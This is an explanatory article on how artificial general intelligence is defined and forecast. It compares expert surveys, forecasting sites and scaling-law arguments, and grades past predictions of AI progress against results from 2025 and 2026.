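# Paths to artificial general intelligence and the surprising claims about when and how it will arrive

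## What counts as AGI, and what does a forecast of it say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the mental work people do as well as capable people do it. The usual contrast is a chess program, which beats every human at chess but can do nothing else. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and sets out eight of them. Some are defined by ability, such as OpenAI's, which refers to doing most economically valuable work at or above human level. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because these concepts differ, a forecast of when one will arrive does not give a date for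 the others.

### How developers build and use current models

The debate centres on large language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning because they all help with prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and a grader scores the attempts, for example by checking whether code runs or an answer is right. Training then makes the high-scoring kind of attempt more likely. This can produce solutions that nobody wrote down, so it goes beyond the imitation of examples in pretraining. After training, users can get more from the same model by using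 more test-time compute. "Compute" means calculation, or the chips that supply it, and using more of it lets the model reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts from which a user or program picks the best.

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, the program carries it out (runs some code, searches the web, edits a file), and the result goes back to the model as new text. This loop repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the job is finished or has failed. Agents in ordinary use in 2026 answer email, edit documents and make sales calls, but are still prone to errors, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In AI research, the best systems complete tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence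 explosion?* (2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) attributes progress to four drivers, pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and the software around agents, and thinks all four are still working.

### Route, date and abruptness

People who argue about AGI are often arguing about several things at once: by what route it will come, when, and how abruptly.

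Possible routes to AGI include larger versions of today's models, a different way of learning, a copy of the brain, and many systems working together. A view about the route doesn't settle the date. People who think current methods lack an essential idea usually predict a later date, but someone could find that idea next year. Current methods could also be sufficient in principle and still take decades if chips or money ran short.

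Abruptness can refer to how AI's abilities arrive or to how quickly AI improves after reaching roughly human level. On the first, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks with steady gains across many. It uses more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled text-based job tasks, and finds mostly steady gains. The second concerns takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and far stronger AI. Gradual progress up to human level could still be followed by a very fast takeoff if AI then speeds up AI research.

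A person can expect AGI to take decades to arrive and still expect rapid change once it does. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and asked about timing and abruptness separately. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The median respondent also gave roughly even odds to the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years.

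Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when widespread products use it and when it measurably affects the economy. By their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Four definitions

Most of the forecasts in the following chapters are for one of four targets. Two of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour, come from the survey by Grace and colleagues. The third comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of scientists, economists, industry figures and skilled forecasters, and is defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The fourth is the superhuman AI researcher, a target of the AI Futures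 Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives its current form.

| Target | What machines must be able to do | Cost limit | Even-odds year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | 2047 (Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | 2116 (same survey) |
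| AGI as LEAP defines it | In every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks | At most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute, asked in 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research, so well that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Left to the company's preference | 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |

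HLMI and full automation of labour both cover physical and mental work, so a machine that can draft a contract but cannot wire a house does not qualify. Grace and colleagues exempted only the parts of work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the machines have to be possible but don't have to be in use.

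LEAP's definition excludes physical work, and therefore robotics, and it allows systems that cost several times as much as the people they match. It is strict in other ways. The system has to be commercially available, so a model that a company keeps to itself does not count. The system may fail at a tenth of the tasks in an occupation such as accountancy, but not at the occupation as a whole. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so professionals who improve with AI's help do not raise the bar.

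The superhuman AI researcher is by far the narrowest target because it covers only one occupation. It could exist before AI could replace bookkeepers or electricians. Forecasters care about it because such a system might help build everything else. Lifland and colleagues distinguish it from a broader target, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026, they all thought the superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive during 2027, and they gave the broader system a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

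The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2116. The rows differ in their definitions, in who answered, and in the year they were asked, and AI changed a great deal between those years. We can measure the effect of wording alone only if the other factors stay the same.

### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

The 2023 survey comes close to doing that. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers about HLMI and 774 about full automation, all drawn from the same population and surveyed in the same month. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

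This is very odd, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to name an occupation that would be left over, so HLMI seems to imply that full automation is already feasible or nearly so. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it. The gap also appeared in other years. The 2016 dates were 2061 for HLMI and 2136 for all occupations, and the 2022 dates were 2060 and 2164. The newest wave, reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, went out in December 2024 and still shows a gap. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations.

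Several things could explain the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, though that could explain a gap of decades only if researchers thought serious disruption quite likely. Before the full-automation question, respondents gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may bring to mind obstacles that "every task" does not. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may picture physical work when they hear "occupation" but not when they hear "task", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment,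 which the question's wording rules out.

These results don't show which date is closer to what AI researchers believe, and many of them may have had no settled belief until they were asked. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers and argued for pooling the two questions. Pooling them and using a different method to combine individual forecasts gives an even-odds year of 2073. Adamczewski also found that other writers had reported the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, far more widely than the date for occupations.

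The form of the question affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. The surveyors asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked the other half for its chance within a set number of years. The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. In the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent asked when HLMI would reach a 50% chance said in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for its chance within 20 years said 30%. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

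### Reading a distribution over years

Once AGI is defined, a careful forecaster spreads 100% of probability over all the possible years, including "never", and reports a few points on the resulting curve rather than a single year. For example, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

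Those three numbers divide the future into four periods, each with a 25% probability: up to 2027, 2028 to 2034, 2035 to 2045, and after 2045. The median is 2034, so the event is as likely as not to happen by then, but it is unlikely to happen in that exact year. If the probability is spread evenly within the second and third periods, 2034 gets under 4%, and each year from 2035 to 2045 gets a little over 2%. The first 25% falls in the short time that remained before the end of 2027, so the probability per year is highest there, and the single most likely year is around 2027, well before the median.

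The average is later than both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the first three quarters of the probability fall in 2027, 2031 and 2040, and the last quarter falls in 2060. The average is then about 2040. Moving the last quarter to 2100 raises the average to about 2050 without changing the forecaster's 25%, 50% and 75% years. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but there is no fixed limit on how late it could arrive, so the average depends heavily on guesses about the latest dates.

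A few extreme answers can badly distort the average of survey forecasts. Among respondents who named the year of a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer in Adamczewski's tabulation was 20 years away, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 1,310 years. For full automation of labour, the mean was about 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve through each person's three answers and average the probabilities for each calendar year, rather than averaging the years themselves.

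But that method mixes each forecaster's uncertainty with disagreement among forecasters. Two forecasters who are each unsure whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2090 can produce the same average curve as one who is certain of 2030 and another who is certain of 2090. Respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed too much for the median curve to represent a typical expert's view. On Adamczewski's pooled measure, the middle half of respondents gave full automation by 2048 anything from a 1% to a 60% chance.

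Forecasts also come with conditions that people tend to leave out when quoting them. The HLMI dates assume that science continues undisturbed, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The median expert on LEAP's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists, and gave 2039, 2050 and 2065 as the 25%, 50% and 75% years if they do. Without that condition, the chance falls to about 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and about 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds year somewhere in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, since the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person. LEAP's dates are also for when most panelists agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after the system itself arrives.

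## When do forecasters expect AGI, and how accurate have they been?

The main forecasts at the end of 2026 put AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to 2098. Some of that spread comes from different definitions, and the rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Many of the forecasters also predicted how AI would progress in 2025 and 2026, so their accuracy can be used to test some common beliefs: that AGI is always twenty years away, that AI is overhyped, and that the people who are best at forecasting in general are the best guides to AI.

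### Current forecasts

Two of the medians below come from Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. Its "general AI" question requires a single system that can pass for human in a long conversation with skilled questioners, do well on exams, write code and assemble a model car. The "weakly general" question replaces assembling the model car with playing an old video game. The superforecasters in the table are people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, which are mostly about politics and economics.

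| Group | When asked | What has to arrive | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (80% chance) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters on the LEAP panel | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 (80% chance) | Forecasting Research Institute |
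| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): every task | 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Full automation of labour: every occupation | 2098 | Portfolio |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | "General AI", including the model car | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | September 2027 | Metaculus |
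| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

The forecasts in the table that predict the latest dates for AGI are also among the oldest. AI Impacts' respondents answered two years ago, and only about one in ten of the researchers it invited took part. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. LEAP's panelists answered more recently, but before the mathematics results of autumn 2026.

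Opinion may have shifted since. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech, 2026) describes an online poll of 103 researchers, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, in which 22% said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll was small and defined AGI more loosely than LEAP did, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Inc. Russia reports that in November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, during a run of scientific results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By AGI, Legg usually means "minimal AGI", which is AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do.

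### How the dates have moved

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The biggest drop came in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are the obvious explanation, though the surveyors did not ask people why they had changed their minds. Grace and colleagues had also widened the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, but found no notable effect on the answers.

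Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers brought forward their expected date for machines doing everything by 13 years. Yet their expected dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. This may be partly because tasks already expected within ten years had less room to move. But the 13-year shift looks more like a change in general outlook than a recalculation based on individual tasks.

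Metaculus forecasts also moved earlier, then stalled. The median for weakly general AI was once January 2026, about 25 years earlier than users had predicted in early 2020, according to The Decoder. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open. For the harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 2030 in February 2025. It is now November 2030, even though AI beat most forecasts in the meantime. The resolution criteria may be the reason. Someone has to show that a single system meets all of them, including assembling a model car, and AI companies have little reason to do that.

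The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median forecasts were later. The median of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was 2028. The group's dates moved later over the rest of 2025. In December it released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, largely because it estimated that AI would speed up research less before that point. In February 2026 the group compared its scenario with actual progress, which it estimated had been about two-thirds as fast as expected. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) gives the group's revised range for AGI as 2029 to 2032.

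The forecasts then moved earlier again. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, lists 2028 as Kokotajlo's April forecast for an "automated coder", AI that could replace the human programmers at an AI company. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the group had raised its estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the pace in the scenario. On 10 November the whole group moved its forecast to 2027.

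The main cause of that last move was a report from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI's contribution alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

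One report can justify a large update if it describes something a model considered very unlikely, because the model was probably wrong. But METR's own estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from the public version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's researchers saw that evidence during 11 weeks at the company, but outsiders can't check it. If their estimate is much too high, the main reason for the return to 2027 no longer holds.

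### Has AGI always been twenty years away?

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, looked for a pattern in predictions like Simon's. From a collection of 257 public statements about AI's future, going back to 1950, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the statement. Predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones whose dates had not yet come.

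Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive late in their own lifetimes, just in time to save them, and found little support for it. Another result, that experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's, was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column that described how each person arrived at the prediction.

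So the joke is partly true. Around twenty years was a very common answer, though most people gave a different one. Public statements are also a skewed sample, because someone who expects human-level AI to take two centuries has little reason to announce it.

Survey results don't fit well with the joke that AGI is always twenty years away. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled researchers in 2012 and 2013 about when machines could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median of 2040 to 2050 for even odds, 27 to 38 years away. AI Impacts' respondents expected to wait 45 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Their forecast date therefore moved 19 years earlier over eight years, whereas a date that was always twenty years away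 would have moved eight years later.

Some individual forecasters have also kept the same date as it drew closer. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote that human-level AI would most likely arrive around 2025, with an average date of 2028, and said his forecast had not changed from earlier years.

The old failures still justify some caution. But they are weak evidence about current forecasts, because people make many premature predictions about anything they badly want that takes a long time to invent.

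### Forecasts scored against 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company heads, the public and himself with about 18 months of results, up to October 2026. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, which Todd joined as a panelist in August 2025. The table gives the main comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The 80% time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

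| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average in every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panelists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
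| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company heads were somewhat too optimistic. A reader would have forecast well by expecting what company heads promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

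Some of the time-horizon forecasts in the table went out of date while LEAP was still collecting them. Its survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

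Todd offers two explanations for the misses. First, AI began improving faster in 2024, and many forecasters, including Todd, assumed progress would slow partway back to the older trend. Second, people misread low benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be much closer to solving the test than it looks.

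The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The median in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050, so this forecast had moved later while the HLMI forecast moved earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, as Inc. Russia reports. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, foresaw it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

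This is limited evidence, because Todd chose the measures and graded forecasts that included some of Todd's own. Several measures also depend on how good models are at mathematics and code, so the table may show one big surprise rather than six separate ones. This is less of a problem for the revenue figures, since customers pay for much more than help with olympiad problems. Todd and most others were more accurate about the wider economy, correctly expecting no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

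### Predictions that came too early

The charge of hype is better supported for predictions that made headlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses.

Four of the following five predictions about AI were wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but radiologists are still in work. In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code by that September. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted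 that AI agents would join the workforce during 2025. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading school mathematics competition, by 2025.

The site picks out the most attention-grabbing predictions, so the hit rate of one in five doesn't come from a fair sample of anyone's forecasts. The misses also differ a lot in size. Hinton's prediction is now five years overdue. Amodei's was wrong for programmers in general but a few months off at Anthropic, where the head of the company's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of its code, according to Observer. Musk's claim is hard to grade without an agreed meaning for "more intelligent than any human".

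The same problem affects the final prediction in the 2026 *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The prediction, which comes due next year, is simply "AGI 2027", with no definition, and Lee asks how anyone will be able to grade it. The report publishes forecasts each autumn and grades them a year later. It rated two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Amodei has also forecast AI that is broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and that forecast is still open.

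Company heads therefore have the most embarrassing public misses but also, on Todd's measures, some of the smallest errors. They see their companies' next models before anyone else does, which helps them predict the coming year or so. But they also raise money based on what they say, and their boldest claims tend to be vague.

### How superforecasters did

In 2022 the organisation that now runs LEAP held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other possible catastrophic risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, read the arguments of people who disagreed with them, and could revise their forecasts. Most of the questions concerned the long run, but some had deadlines that have since passed.

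Four of those questions were about AI. Three concerned how well AI would score by mid-2025 on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores AI reached, while AI experts had assigned 21%, 25% and 44%. The fourth was about AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of gold by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all the questions that had come due, including those unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

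Superforecasters earned their name on questions about events such as elections or wars over a few months, rather than on questions about AI. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On such questions, forecasters usually do well to start from how often similar events happen and assume that little will change. That approach produced poor forecasts of AI developments after 2022.

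Superforecasters have since changed their minds. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that AGI would exist by 2050, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the judge. Now the median superforecaster on LEAP gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, expects it by 2047. The judge and the definition are different, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it is clearly toward earlier dates. On LEAP, superforecasters even expect slightly faster progress than the experts, with AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028 rather than 2030.

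AI systems now match superforecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, but nobody knows whether that skill extends to a question as unfamiliar as when AGI will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and that researchers are still working out how quickly performance falls on unfamiliar kinds of question.

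### Do short-term results say anything about AGI dates?

Almost all forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean AGI will also come sooner than they expect. A crude calculation shows how much the date could change if it does. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. It reached 94% about 13 months later, in roughly a fifth of the expected time. If the LEAP experts' 24-year wait for AGI shrank by the same factor, their forecast would move from 2050 to 2031.

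The calculation treats AGI as one more benchmark, but on most definitions AGI arrives only when the last of the necessary abilities does. A forecaster might expect AI to do research-level mathematics by 2040 and to run a months-long office project without help by 2050, and therefore expect AGI in 2050. If AI then masters the mathematics in 2026, the forecaster should change the AGI date only if whatever made mathematics easier than expected will also help with the office project. More compute and better training in general might help with both. But if mathematics came early because a program can check a mathematical answer, the office project might not come any sooner, since nothing comparable can check whether it went well.

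Respondents to the AI Impacts survey in 2024 expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2042 and the solution of a famous mathematics problem 12 years later. They got the order wrong, because machines solved the problem first, about 28 years earlier than the respondents expected. Since this happened without HLMI, it doesn't show that their HLMI forecast is also 28 years too late.

The organisers of the persuasion tournament checked whether participants who had been more accurate on the short-term questions held different views about the long-run risk of catastrophe, and found almost no relationship. The test concerned risk rather than AGI dates, but it suggests that picking out the best short-term forecasters would not have settled the long-term argument.

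Some predictions of AGI, like Simon's, have already failed, but those failures are little help in deciding which of today's forecasters to trust. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts have resolved to check how well calibrated the field's methods are. They see some support for earlier dates because surveys, forecasting sites and compute-based models have all moved in that direction. But the people behind these methods follow the same news and read one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

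AI progress over the past two years was faster than forecasters predicted, which is a good reason to move slow forecasts earlier but doesn't establish by how many years. These misses matter most for narrow targets like the superhuman AI researcher, which depends heavily on coding and mathematics, where AI improved quickly. They matter less for LEAP's AGI, which has to handle every desk job, because the benchmarks in Todd's comparison cover very little of that work.

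## Can scaling up today's language models reach AGI?

The boldest case for an early date is that AGI needs no further big idea. On this view, predicting text at a large enough scale, followed by reinforcement learning, will be enough, and the rest is mostly engineering and money. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) presented this argument in *Will scaling work?* as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, along with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right and language models were a dead end. The three years since have tested many of the points in that debate.

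### What the scaling law predicts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so a lower loss is better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-seven chance would have a loss of about 1.95.

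Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the size term to about 45% of its previous value.

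Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a bigger model only by using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and far more text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection.

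The constants they published were slightly off because their fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies those numbers to Chinchilla and two imaginary larger models.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
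|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times larger, ten times the data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |
| A further tenfold in both | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.0164 | 0.0140 | 1.8476 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.088, or 4.4%, and the second by 0.039, or 2%. With the original constants, the first step's fall is still small, at about 6%. The figures for the larger models are rough extrapolations, though. *Skaling* (2026) found that the formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in two sets of training runs, but that its errors were three to six times as large for runs far outside the range used to fit it.

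### Why a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in skill

More than 90% of Chinchilla's predicted loss is the floor, E, which no model can remove. The removable part falls by more than half in the first step, from 0.157 to 0.069. People can therefore describe the same trend very differently. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. By the formula above, about 50 times as much compute would halve the removable part, but no amount would halve the whole loss.

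A language model learns grammar and common facts early because they help it predict almost every sentence. The errors that remain include mistakes on tokens that are hard to predict without understanding the subject, such as the number at the end of a long calculation. That number is the only token a user of the calculation cares about, but getting it right barely lowers the average loss because it is one token among hundreds.

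A small improvement in accuracy at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

OpenAI has published the losses of its own models, measured on its internal code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began solving open problems in mathematics. (These numbers are not comparable with those in the table, because code is a different kind of text.)

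OpenAI also acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious gap in the case for scaling. The formula predicts a model's loss before it is built, but no formula converts loss into abilities such as running an office, so we can't use a scaling law to work out how large a model would have to be to count as AGI.

### What came after pretraining

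Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. The models still got much better. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that difference in capability came from reinforcement learning.

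This kind of reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program can check, and a model that sometimes gets them right. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, training can reinforce whatever it did that time. As its success rate rises to 10% and then 90%, the developer moves on to harder problems. The method depends on pretraining because there is nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found that scores followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, eventually levelling off, and that larger models levelled off at higher scores.

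Reinforcement learning also taught models to make good use of longer reasoning. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that this accounted for most of the early gains. In one comparison, training made the model somewhat better at a fixed length of reasoning, but the ability to reason about 30 times longer helped more. OpenAI's launch chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows the score on a school mathematics competition rising from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times as much test-time compute. But the returns run out. Ord notes that in data from METR, agents' results stalled as spending on each task rose, whereas a human programmer paid for eight times as long can complete a task about eight times as long.

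Another way to use test-time compute is to make many separate attempts at a problem. For some problems, recognising a right answer is much easier than finding one, a difference researchers call the generator–verifier gap. If a model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each independent try, fifty tries give it a 92% chance of producing at least one valid proof. A proof checker can pick out a valid proof, whereas a user without one would have no way to choose between fifty confident-looking proofs. The developer can also add the checked proof to the next model's training data.

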